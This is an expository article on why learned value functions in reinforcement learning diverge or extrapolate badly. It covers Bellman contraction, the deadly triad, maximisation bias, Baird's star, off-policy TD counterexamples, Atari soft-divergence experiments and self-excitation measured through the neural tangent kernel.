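# Divergence and extrapolation error in learned value functions

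## Value functions, bootstrapping and off-policy learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. Many of its algorithms learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. These estimates can diverge, growing without bound during training, sometimes even when the correct value is zero everywhere. They can also be badly wrong about actions missing from the training data, which is called extrapolation error. The program then tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Both problems stem from training the value function toward targets that include its own estimates of later states.

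### States, returns and values

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a reward r and a new state s′ follow. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Three cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃, form a column with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit, below s₃, gives a reward of 1. Every other move, including leaving by the top, gives a reward of 0. Either exit ends the episode.

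The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from s₁ collects its reward on the third move, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. With γ = 1 a detour would cost nothing, and the agent in s₂ would have no reason to prefer down to up. Discounting also puts a ceiling on returns. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. (In the column the reward comes only once, so the ceiling there is 1.)

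A value function gives the expected return under a particular policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. For the policy that always moves down, V is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the three cells. For a policy that flips a coin at every step, V is about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. Q is more useful for choosing actions because it gives a value for each one. Under the best policy, Q(s₂, down) is 0.9 and Q(s₂, up) is 0.73, so moving down is better in s₂.

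These values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

where the inner sum runs over next states and rewards. For the coin-flipping policy in s₂ the right-hand side is ½ × 0.9 × 0.17 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.67, which gives back 0.38. The equation for the best possible policy has a maximum over actions where this one has an average.

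The equation also yields an algorithm. Take any table of guesses, one entry per state, compute the right-hand side for every state, and write the results into a new table. This operation is the Bellman operator, B. Now apply it to two different tables, V and U. The rewards are the same in both and cancel, and what is left at each state is γ times an average of the differences between the tables. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so

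maxₛ |BV(s) − BU(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |V(s) − U(s)|

A mapping that shrinks distances in this way is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, here the true value function, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 is guaranteed to fall below 1 after 22 sweeps, while with γ = 0.99 the same guarantee requires 230. The version with the maximum is also a contraction, because when several numbers change, their maximum changes by no more than the largest individual change.

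### Learning from samples

Applying the Bellman operator requires the transition probabilities, but a learning agent usually has only samples. One option, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards that followed state s, and move V(s) toward that return. The return is correct on average but noisy, because it depends on many random events.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single transition from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

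V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is a small step size. The quantity r + γV(s′) is the training target, and the bracket as a whole is the TD error. Training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is bootstrapping. Q-learning applies the same idea to the best policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Murphy runs this on the column with every entry starting at 0 and η = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders, and only its last move, down from s₃, changes an estimate, setting Q(s₃, down) to 1. In the second episode, the update for the move from s₂ to s₃ uses that non-zero estimate, and Q(s₂, down) becomes 0.9. Q(s₁, down) reaches 0.81 only in the third episode. Information moves back one step per visit, and an error in the estimate for a later state would spread in the same way.

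Between TD and Monte Carlo lies the n-step return, which uses n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

A three-step return from s₁ on a straight walk down includes the real reward, so it would give 0.81 at the first attempt. The estimate at the end of an n-step return has weight γⁿ, and van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that the expected contraction improves correspondingly, from γ with one step to γ² with two. However, longer returns are noisier, and when the data come from another policy, the intermediate actions may be ones the policy under evaluation would never take.

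### Whose data

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the action the agent takes next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, compare the two on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the agent picks its move at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa's values account for those random moves, so it settles on a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training. Q-learning's policy is still the better one for an agent that makes no random moves.

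Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it evaluates the policy that generates its data. Q-learning is off-policy, so it learns the value of one policy, called the target policy, from data collected by another, called the behaviour policy. The target policy is unrelated to the training target.

Off-policy learning lets an algorithm train on old data. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the algorithm draws random batches from it, so that it can reuse each transition many times and avoid batches of near-identical neighbouring moments. Training on the buffer is off-policy because its transitions come from a mixture of the agent's past policies. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, used a replay buffer. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an existing system, with no new interaction.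 An online agent that overrates an action will eventually try it, and the poor reward will lower the estimate, but an offline agent cannot correct its estimates this way.

Q-learning also has to find the highest-valued action at every update. This is trivial with two actions, but with continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, it requires solving an optimisation problem. A common solution is to train a separate policy π, called the actor, to output the action that maximises the value function, called the critic. The critic's target then becomes r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

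### Shared parameters and the semi-gradient

A table with one entry per state works for three cells but not for camera images, because there are more possible images than atoms in the universe. Function approximation instead computes the values from a much smaller set of shared parameters w, using a neural network or a weighted sum of features. Because the parameters are shared, updating w to change one state's value also changes the values of other states.

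Suppose the column's values have to take the form V(sᵢ) = i × w, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The agent moves down from s₃ and gets its reward, so the TD error there is 1. In a table with step size 0.1, the entry for s₃ would rise to 0.1 and nothing else would change. Here the update is

w ← w + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

where ∇V(s), the gradient, is the rate at which V(s) changes with w, in this case 3. The weight becomes 0.3, and the three values become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. States s₁ and s₂ have gained value without a visit. That is the point of function approximation (the gain is even in the right direction) and also the source of the trouble.

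The TD update resembles gradient descent on the squared TD error but omits part of the gradient. The target also depends on w, through V(s′), so the full derivative would have ∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′) where the TD update has only ∇V(s). TD treats the target as a constant, which is why Sutton and Barto call it a semi-gradient method. Gradient descent with small enough steps reduces its objective, but the TD update, as Murphy notes, is not the gradient of any objective, so nothing in its form prevents it from diverging.

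### Maximisation bias

The maximum in Q-learning's target also biases the target upward when value estimates are noisy. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest estimate then averages about 1.54, even though each estimate is unbiased. The figure would be 0.56 with two actions and about 2.5 with a hundred. With a discount factor of 0.9, the preceding state's target is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39. Averaging a hundred independent samples for each estimate would shrink the errors tenfold and reduce the bias in the maximum to 0.15.

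Sutton and Barto show the effect on behaviour with a two-state problem. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to B, where each of many actions gives a random reward with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore has a lower expected return, yet Q-learning at first strongly favours it because some of the many noisy estimates at B are bound to be positive by chance. This happens with a table of values, without function approximation.

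Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two value functions with separately sampled errors. It uses one to choose the action with the highest value and the other to estimate that action's value. In the ten-action example, the estimate would average 0, because the error that made an action look good in one function is unrelated to its error in the other. On the two-state problem, Double Q-learning removes nearly all of the preference for left.

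### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". A value function can diverge when all three are present. This can happen even without noise, when evaluating one fixed policy in a fully known environment, as the small counterexamples in the next section show.

Giving up any of the three has drawbacks. Function approximation is the hardest to do without because large problems have too many states for a table. Bootstrapping saves memory and computation, since an algorithm can process each transition as it arrives and then discard it, and it often learns faster from the same data. Sutton and Barto concede that on-policy methods are often adequate, but an agent needs off-policy learning to learn from logs, replay old experience, or learn about many policies at once from a single stream of experience,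 which is the use they care about most.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* use the slogan "Any two are OK, but not all three". The textbook states more cautiously that instability *can be avoided* when only two of the ingredients are present. How strong a claim this is depends on which ingredient is missing.

Tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values with probability 1, whatever policy collects the data, provided that the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule and every state-action pair keeps receiving updates. A fixed dataset that lacks some state-action pairs violates the second condition. The table entry for a missing pair keeps its initial value, and if that value is high, the maximum in the update will select it.

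Without bootstrapping, the targets are real returns, which do not depend on w. The method is then true gradient descent and converges at least to a local optimum. In off-policy learning, each return must be weighted by the probability of its actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin flip and the target policy always moves down. A sequence of ten downward moves then gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but only one sequence in 1,024 is expected to match, and all others get a weight of 0. The estimate does not diverge and is correct on average, but at that length it varies so much that it is close to useless.

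With on-policy data, TD is guaranteed to converge when the policy is fixed and the function approximation is linear (a weighted sum of features). This guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general. The solution TD converges to may not be the best one the features allow. For continuing tasks, its mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible with those features, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

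In the one-weight column, for example, an agent that always walks down from s₁ visits each cell equally often. The TD error times the gradient is 0.8w at s₁, 1.4w at s₂ and 3 − 9w at s₃. These sum to 3 − 6.8w, so learning converges where this is zero, at w ≈ 0.44. The estimates are then 0.44, 0.88 and 1.32, against true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The weight with the smallest squared error is 0.40, and TD's squared error is about a tenth larger. The −9w from s₃ stabilizes w. If the data never included s₃, the sum would be 2.2w, and any positive w would grow without limit.

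Van Hasselt and colleagues add that each of the three ingredients is a matter of degree. Longer n-step returns bootstrap less, a larger network may share less between states, and how an algorithm samples its replay buffer makes the data more or less off-policy.

### Three failures that look alike

People often use "divergence" for any failure of a learned value function, but the word then covers three problems with different causes. In unbounded divergence, shown in the column without s₃, each update enlarges the error that drives the next one, so the parameters grow without bound. Target networks, which are delayed copies of the value network that supply the training targets, can slow this growth without stopping it.

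The column with s₃ shows convergence to a bad answer. The weight has settled, so more training on the same data would not change it. A plot of the parameters would not reveal the problem, because convergence to the wrong point looks the same as convergence to the right one. Better features would help here, but reducing the step size would not.

In the remaining type of failure, values are finite but too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues use the term "soft divergence" for estimates that exceed the largest possible true value. In their Atari experiments, rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so any estimate with an absolute value above 100 had to be wrong. The categories can overlap, since the settled estimate of 1.32 for s₃ also exceeds the column's ceiling of 1. This test misses some large errors. For example, an estimate of 60 for an action truly worth 5 would stay below the Atari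 ceiling of 100.

The effect of such an error on the agent's choice of action depends less on its size than on which estimates it changes. Adding 50 to the estimate of every action in a state leaves the choice there unchanged, but adding 0.2 to Q(s₂, up) alone, raising it from 0.73 to 0.93, makes the agent in s₂ move away from the reward. The new estimate is still below the ceiling. An agent learning online would try the move, and the estimate would come down. A fixed dataset in which nobody ever moved up from s₂ contains no return to check the estimate against.

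## How the three ingredients make a linear value function diverge

### Two states and one weight

The three-cell column of the previous section diverged once s₃ dropped out of the data. A smaller example, which van Hasselt and colleagues credit to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, has two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The two estimates share one weight, with V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w, so the features can represent the true values exactly with w = 0.

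For an update at state 1, the target is 2γw and the current estimate is w, so the TD error is (2γ − 1)w. The gradient is 1, so the update adds η(2γ − 1)w to w, where η is the step size. If γ is above ½, this change has the same sign as w, and every update at state 1 pushes w further from zero. Raising w brings V(1) closer to the old target, but it also raises the target by 2γ times as much. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and a hundred updates multiply it by about 11,500. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because the multiplier 1 + 0.98η is above 1 for any positive η.

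Updates at state 2 pull the other way. The TD error there is −2(1 − γ)w and the gradient is 2, so the change is proportional to −4(1 − γ)w. At γ = 0.99 that is −0.04w, against +0.98w at state 1. The pull is weak because state 2's target is 99% of its own estimate. If a share p of the updates falls on state 1 and the rest on state 2, the average update is proportional to

[p(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − p)(1 − γ)] w

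With equal sampling the bracket is 3γ − 2.5, so w diverges for γ above 5/6. More generally, w avoids divergence only if the share of updates at state 1 is at most 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). This limit is a third at γ = 0.9, about 4% at γ = 0.99 and 0.4% at γ = 0.999.

The data here are off-policy, even with only one action, because the states are not updated in proportion to how often the target policy would visit them. Suppose a second action led back to state 1 from either state, and the behaviour policy chose each action half the time while the target policy never chose the second. Half the data would then come from state 1. Weighting each transition by the ratio of action probabilities would remove the return moves and double the weight of the others, but state 1 would still receive half the updates. Resets can also cause divergence. If a simulator cuts off every run after 25 steps and restarts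 in state 1, state 1 gets 4% of the updates, which is just enough for divergence at γ = 0.99, provided that the last update of each run still bootstraps.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a less artificial example, from economists' models of how people make sequences of choices. One estimation method keeps only the logged transitions in which the person took a chosen reference action, then bootstraps as though the person always took it. Someone who always took that action would generally visit the states in different proportions from those in the filtered log.

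### Removing one ingredient at a time

Without bootstrapping, the target at both states is the real return, 0. The changes are then −w at state 1 and −4w at state 2, so w shrinks for every p. Longer n-step returns reduce the effect of bootstrapping gradually, because they replace γ with γⁿ in the formula. At γ = 0.99, stopping the divergence takes 19-step returns with equal sampling and 69-step returns if all the updates fall on state 1.

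Replacing the shared weight with a table also stops the divergence. Each update moves V(1) toward γV(2) without changing V(2), so the target no longer moves away from the estimate. But if V(2) starts at 2 and is never updated, V(1) settles at 1.98. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried something in between, adding one learnable parameter u so that each estimate became w × (feature + u). With equal sampling, the estimates first grew as though they were diverging and then fell back to 0.

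With on-policy data, the agent leaves state 1 after one step and then stays in state 2. The share p tends to 0, the bracket approaches −4(1 − γ), and w converges, though slowly. At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks w by 0.4%.

### The matrix of the expected update

With several weights, the number in the bracket becomes a matrix. Let φ(s) be the vector of features of state s, so that V(s) = w · φ(s), and let d(s) be the share of updates that fall on s. Averaged over the data, the TD update is

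w ← w + η(b − Aw)

A = Σₛ d(s) φ(s) [φ(s) − γφ′(s)]ᵀ

b = Σₛ d(s) r(s) φ(s)

where φ′(s) is the average feature vector of the state that comes next and r(s) is the average reward. In the two-state example, A is a single number, the bracket with its sign reversed. In the column it was 6.8 with s₃ in the data and −2.2 without it, leaving aside a constant factor.

If A is invertible, the update has one fixed point, w* = A⁻¹b. Let e = w − w* be the error in the weights. Each update turns e into (I − ηA)e. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue, so each update multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηλ. If all eigenvalues have positive real parts, a small enough step size η shrinks the error in every direction. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, the weights diverge from almost every starting point, whatever the step size.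 Rewards appear only in b, so they move the fixed point but don't affect stability, and the standard counterexamples can therefore set every reward to 0. Gradient and emphatic TD methods, described in a later section, change the update so that its matrix is stable.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that on-policy TD with linear features converges when d is the policy's steady-state distribution, the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. The proof measures the size of a value function by its mean square under d, ‖V‖² = Σ d(s)V(s)². Replacing each V(s) with the average of V over the possible next states cannot increase this size. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the new mean square is at most the average of V(s′)² over next states. If the current states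 follow the steady-state distribution, so do the next states, and this average equals ‖V‖².

Looking one step ahead therefore cannot increase the function's norm, and discounting multiplies the norm by γ, so the Bellman operator is a contraction in this norm as well. Its output may not be representable with the features, but replacing functions with their nearest representable ones, in the same norm, never increases the distance between them, so the combination is still a contraction. For A, the same argument gives wᵀAw ≥ (1 − γ)‖V‖², which is positive for any non-zero w as long as no feature is redundant.

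The step about next states fails under another distribution. In the two-state example with equal sampling, the mean square of the estimates is 2.5w². The next state's estimate is 2w from both states, so the mean square one step ahead is 4w². A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the estimates far too little to offset this increase. The best fit to the two targets is a new weight of 1.2γw, so refitting w completely in every round would still multiply it by about 1.19 each time. The weight grows exactly when γ exceeds 5/6, the same threshold as before, because 1.2γ is then greater than 1.

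In the short conference version of *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report a converse to the on-policy convergence result. For any sampling distribution that differs from the steady-state one, TD diverges for some process with that steady state and some set of features. Some problems tolerate a large mismatch, as the two-state example does at γ = 0.9, but even when the mismatch is small, guaranteeing convergence requires some knowledge of the features and the transitions.

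### Baird's star

The two-state example has fewer weights than states, and adding one parameter stopped the divergence. But a linear value function can also diverge when it has enough features, as it does in Leemon Baird's star, published in 1995.

The star has six outer states and a centre, state 7. One action leads to the centre from anywhere, and the other leads to a random outer state. The behaviour policy picks the first action one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. The target policy always goes to the centre. All rewards are 0. In the simplest version, which only evaluates the target policy, the estimates are

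V(i) = 2wᵢ + w₈ for the outer states i = 1, …, 6

V(7) = w₇ + 2w₈

There are eight weights for seven states, and they can represent any value function at all.

Suppose w₇ starts at 10, the other weights start at 1, and γ = 0.99. The estimated value is 3 at each outer state and 12 at the centre, so the target for every state is 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 at each outer state and −0.12 at the centre. All seven states share w₈, so its updates sum to 6 × 8.88 − 2 × 0.12, or about 53, times the step size, and w₈ rises steeply.

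The estimates never settle because the target for the outer states rises faster than their own estimates do. Suppose the TD error at each outer state is δ. Leaving out the step size, one update at each of them raises every outer estimate by 10δ, of which 4δ comes through its own weight wᵢ and 6δ through the shared weight w₈. The same updates raise the centre's estimate by 12δ, because w₈ counts twice there. Updates at the centre slow this rise a little, and with them included, the star diverges for γ above 15/17, or about 0.88. At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the estimates eventually grow about elevenfold every thousand updates. The weights w₁ to w₆ and w₈ grow together, while w₇ slowly decreases.

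Unlike the two-state example, the star would converge if the program completely refitted all the weights in every round, because it would then match its targets exactly and behave like a table. The star diverges because each TD update moves only part of the way to its target, and the resulting change in the shared weight affects the states' values unevenly.

Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, ran Q-learning on a version of the star that gives a reward of 10 for every step in the centre. The agent was ε-greedy, meaning it took a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.5, the estimates converged at γ = 0.95 and diverged at γ = 0.99. With a smaller ε, they also converged at γ = 0.99. An agent that has learned to prefer the centre stays there unless it explores, so a smaller ε means more updates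 at the one state where updates keep the weights from growing. But as ε approaches zero, so do some eigenvalues of the update matrix, which slows learning.

### Stable but wrong

A stable matrix guarantees that TD converges, but off-policy the solution can be inaccurate. J. Zico Kolter showed in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) that its error can be arbitrarily large even when the features can represent the true values well.

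The two-state example can reproduce this if it has rewards. Let γ = 0.9, let the move out of state 1 pay −4, and let every step in state 2 pay 1. The true values are then 5 and 10, which w = 5 represents exactly, and TD finds this weight for any p below a third. Now change the first reward from −4 to −3.9. The true values become 5.1 and 10, and a weight of about 5.01 would still be nearly perfect. TD ends up here instead:

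| Share of updates at state 1 | A | Estimate for state 1 (true value 5.1) | Estimate for state 2 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 5.04 | 10.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 5.75 | 11.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.004 | 13.25 | 26.5 |
| 0.333 | 0.0004 | 88.25 | 176.5 |
| 0.34 | −0.008 | diverges | diverges |

The resting point is b/A, so as A nears zero, a tiny misfit in the features turns into a huge error in w. Kang treats the stability of the update and the features' ability to represent the true values as two separate obstacles. If the update is stable and the representation is exact, TD gets the right answer. The table shows that a nearly exact representation can still leave a large error when the update is only just stable. It would also be hard to tell from a training curve which row of the table applied. With a share of 0.33 and a step size of 0.1, w needs about 2,500 updates to cover the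 first 63% of the distance to its resting point, and it looks as though it is diverging the whole time.

### On-policy divergence with a nonlinear function

The on-policy guarantee depends on linear features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear value function with a single parameter that diverges even when the data is on-policy.

The example has three states in a ring. From each state, the process stays or moves to the next with equal probability, and all rewards are 0. The three estimates add up to zero, so they can be drawn as a point in a plane, with the correct answer at the origin. Averaging over next states moves this point halfway to the origin and turns it by 60 degrees. If the estimates could move freely in the plane, they would follow their target inward to the origin.

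The estimates can only move along the curve that θ traces out, a spiral that winds slowly outward as θ increases. The target is closer to the origin, which pulls θ back down the spiral, but it is also 60 degrees ahead in the outward-winding direction, which pulls θ forward. On a spiral that widens by 5% per radian, with γ = 0.99, the forward pull is about 0.43 and the backward pull about 0.04, in the same units, so θ increases. The target turns with the estimates and stays 60 degrees ahead, so they keep moving outward, ending each full turn 37% further from the origin. Gradient descent on the true error would move them inward along the spiral.

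The function is smooth, but nobody would choose it for a real problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call it contrived and describe it as "a warning rather than a ban". They leave open whether neural networks can also diverge.

### When the behaviour policy follows the estimates

The linear counterexamples all fix in advance how often each state gets an update. An agent that learns online usually prefers the actions it currently rates highest, so its data change along with its weights. Meyn proved that, with the right kind of exploration, this dependence is enough to keep linear Q-learning bounded without a target network, a limit on the weights, or any other change to the update rule.

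The behaviour policy in the theorem takes a random action with probability ε. Otherwise it uses a softmax, which picks action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s, a)). A larger κ favours actions with higher estimates more strongly. The temperature, 1/κ, depends on the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. Once ‖w‖ is above 1, κ equals a constant κ₀ divided by ‖w‖. Doubling all the weights then leaves the action probabilities unchanged, and the policy never becomes so sharp that a small change in large weights flips it from one action to another.

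If κ₀ is large enough and ε is below (1 − γ)²/((1 − γ)² + γ²), the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound, whatever their initial values. This limit on ε is 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and about one random action in 9,800 at γ = 0.99. The condition is sufficient, so a larger ε may still keep the weights bounded on a given problem.

The proof works because Q-learning's target policy is the greedy one. A nearly greedy agent visits states almost as its target policy would, and the on-policy argument almost applies. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, put the core of it in one inequality for the average update h(w):

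w · h(w) ≤ −β‖w‖² + C‖w‖

for some positive constants β and C. When ‖w‖ exceeds C/β, the right-hand side is negative, and the average update points back toward the origin. Closer in, the inequality allows the weights to do anything.

This is consistent with Baird's star, where the behaviour policy goes to the centre one time in seven whatever the weights are. An agent that followed its estimates would go to the centre more often as the estimates for doing so rose, and its updates there would pull those estimates down. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) compares the two kinds of policy on a problem with a single weight, w. There are only two greedy policies, one for positive w and one for negative w, so under a coin-flipping behaviour policy the average update plotted against w forms two straight lines that meet at w = 0. Depending on the costs and features,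 this graph can cross zero once, twice or never. When it crosses twice, the weight diverges from some starting points, and when it never crosses, there is no solution for the algorithm to find. With the adaptive softmax policy, the weight stayed bounded in all three cases.

The experimental support for the theorem is weaker than the proof. Liu and colleagues ran unmodified linear Q-learning on a version of Baird's star with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, and the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps in all ten runs. This is encouraging because that ε is about a thousand times Meyn's limit. However, in the version they describe, every action leads to the centre, so after its first step an agent would never make the updates to the outer states that cause the star to diverge.

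A bound on the weights is also little evidence of their accuracy. Liu and colleagues prove that the influence of the starting weights fades at a known rate, but that a constant remains that, unlike in the tabular case, does not shrink with more data. In a follow-up, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove stronger kinds of guarantee for the linear case, again only for reaching a bounded region. They consider this usually the best possible result without strong assumptions about the problem, and note that linear Sarsa can keep moving around inside such a region forever, whatever the step size.

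Mehta and Meyn also show that bounded weights can converge to values that give a bad policy, even when the features are ideal. Their example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, with costs in place of rewards. One of the two features is the true optimal Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) represent it exactly. The other is the optimal Q-function for an altered table of costs. Under the adaptive policy, a second stable solution lies very close to (0, 1). In 500 runs from the same starting point, chosen to lie between the two solutions, roughly half ended at each.

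The wrong solution persists because it is consistent with almost everything the agent sees. The altered costs equal the real ones for action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, which are the actions that look best under the wrong estimates. The agent hardly ever tries action 1 in state 0 because its estimated cost is 8.57, but it is the best action there, and the true optimal cost is 2.92. The example's transition probabilities imply that an agent following the wrong policy from state 0 incurs a cost of 6.56, more than twice the optimum. Under a purely random behaviour policy, this problem has only the correct solution. An adaptive policy therefore protects against unbounded growth, but it can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct its estimates.

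None of this rules out divergence when an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. The theorems require the data to change as the weights grow, but in a fixed dataset the share of each state and action stays the same however large the estimates get. For example, in a log of Baird's star collected with his behaviour policy, there would still be six updates at the outer states for every one at the centre, even after the estimates had passed a million. An action that nobody took has a share of zero, a case covered in a later section. Large replay buffers fall in between, because old transitions leave slowly, and the theorems do not cover them.

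## Divergence in neural networks

DQN has all three elements of the deadly triad, yet it and many of its successors learned to play many Atari games well. For two decades, most known examples of divergence were contrived. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues ran the first large test of how often divergence happens in practice.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

They trained variants of DQN on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for more than 57,000 runs in total. They varied each ingredient by degrees, using returns of one, three or ten steps, networks of four sizes, and either uniform replay or prioritised replay, which samples transitions with large TD errors more often. They counted any estimate beyond 100, the ceiling on true values, as soft divergence.

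No run diverged so far that its numbers overflowed, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning.

Maximisation bias caused part of this. Plain Q-learning uses the current network both to pick the next action and to value it. The rate fell to 33% when a delayed copy of the network picked the action and the current network still valued it. It was about 10% with double Q-learning as DQN's successors use it, where the current network picks the action and the delayed copy values it. Using the delayed copy for both, as DQN does, was also among the most stable choices. So some of DQN's success comes from this delayed copy, called the target network, which keeps an update from immediately moving its own target.

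Longer returns reduced divergence most. With plain Q-learning, 94% of the one-step runs showed soft divergence, compared with 21% of the ten-step runs. Prioritised replay raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. At the strongest setting of prioritisation, a transition with ten times the TD error was sampled a hundred times as often, so a state's share of the updates depended little on how often any policy would visit it. Reweighting the updates to correct for this reduced divergence somewhat.

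With plain Q-learning, the divergence rate rose from 53% for the smallest networks to 67% for the largest. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected large networks to diverge less because they would behave more like tables. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every network size.

Runs with impossible values tended to play badly, but the link was loose. Some plain Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still scored reasonably well, presumably because the errors left the ranking of the actions mostly intact. The largest networks had both the most unrealistic values and many of the best scores. The best single setting across all games even used plain Q-learning, the target most prone to divergence, together with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. (The runs were short, about 20 million frames each, so these scores describe early learning.)

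In many runs, the estimates shot up past a million early in training and then fell back below 100. This never happens in the linear examples with a fixed stream of data.

### How growth can reverse itself

The two-state example recovers in the same way once it has the extra parameter u, which makes its estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With γ = 0.99 and equal sampling, the TD updates at the two states add up to changes per round proportional to

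for w: (0.94 + 0.93u − 0.02u²) w

for u: (0.96 − 0.02u) w²

At the start u is 0 and w grows as it did before. But u grows too, which at first speeds up the growth of w. The expression for w turns negative only when u passes about 47.5. Since u keeps rising toward 48, it eventually passes that value. From then on w shrinks to 0, which brings both estimates to 0 as well. If w starts at 1 and the steps are small, V(2) climbs from 2 to about 2,300 before it falls.

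By then the two states have nearly the same features, effectively 49 and 50 instead of 1 and 2, so an update that raises V(1) raises V(2) by only slightly more instead of twice as much. The downward updates at state 2 are then strong enough to outweigh the upward updates at state 1.

A neural network has many parameters that could readjust its features like this. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out only a resemblance to the Atari runs, and did not look inside the networks to see what had stopped the growth.

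### Self-excitation

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose estimates diverge. It explains the divergence using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step at one input changes the network's output at another. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the estimate at x and at x′. In a table, k is 0 for any two different entries, and with linear features it is φ(x) · φ(x′).

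Take a single transition from a state-action pair x to a next state, and let x′ be that next state together with the action the network currently rates highest there. Write u for the TD error. (The extra parameter of the two-state example plays no part here.) A small update raises the estimate at x by ηk(x, x)u. Because the parameters are shared, it also raises the estimate at x′ by ηk(x′, x)u, and the target rises by γ times that amount. The new TD error is therefore

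u ← [1 + η(γk(x′, x) − k(x, x))] u

If γk(x′, x) is larger than k(x, x), the target rises faster than the prediction. Each update then widens the gap it was meant to close, which makes the next update larger. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the original two-state example, updates at state 1 have k(1, 1) = 1 and k(2, 1) = 2, so the inner bracket is 2γ − 1, the same factor that drove w away from zero.

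A whole dataset works the same way. Let u now be the list of all TD errors, X the state-action pairs in the data, and X* the next states with their highest-rated actions. Then

u ← (I + ηA)u

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

where G(X*, X) is the table of kernel values between the two sets. The errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one for the linear update matrix, where positive eigenvalues meant stability.) Yue and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of A as a warning signal and name it the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

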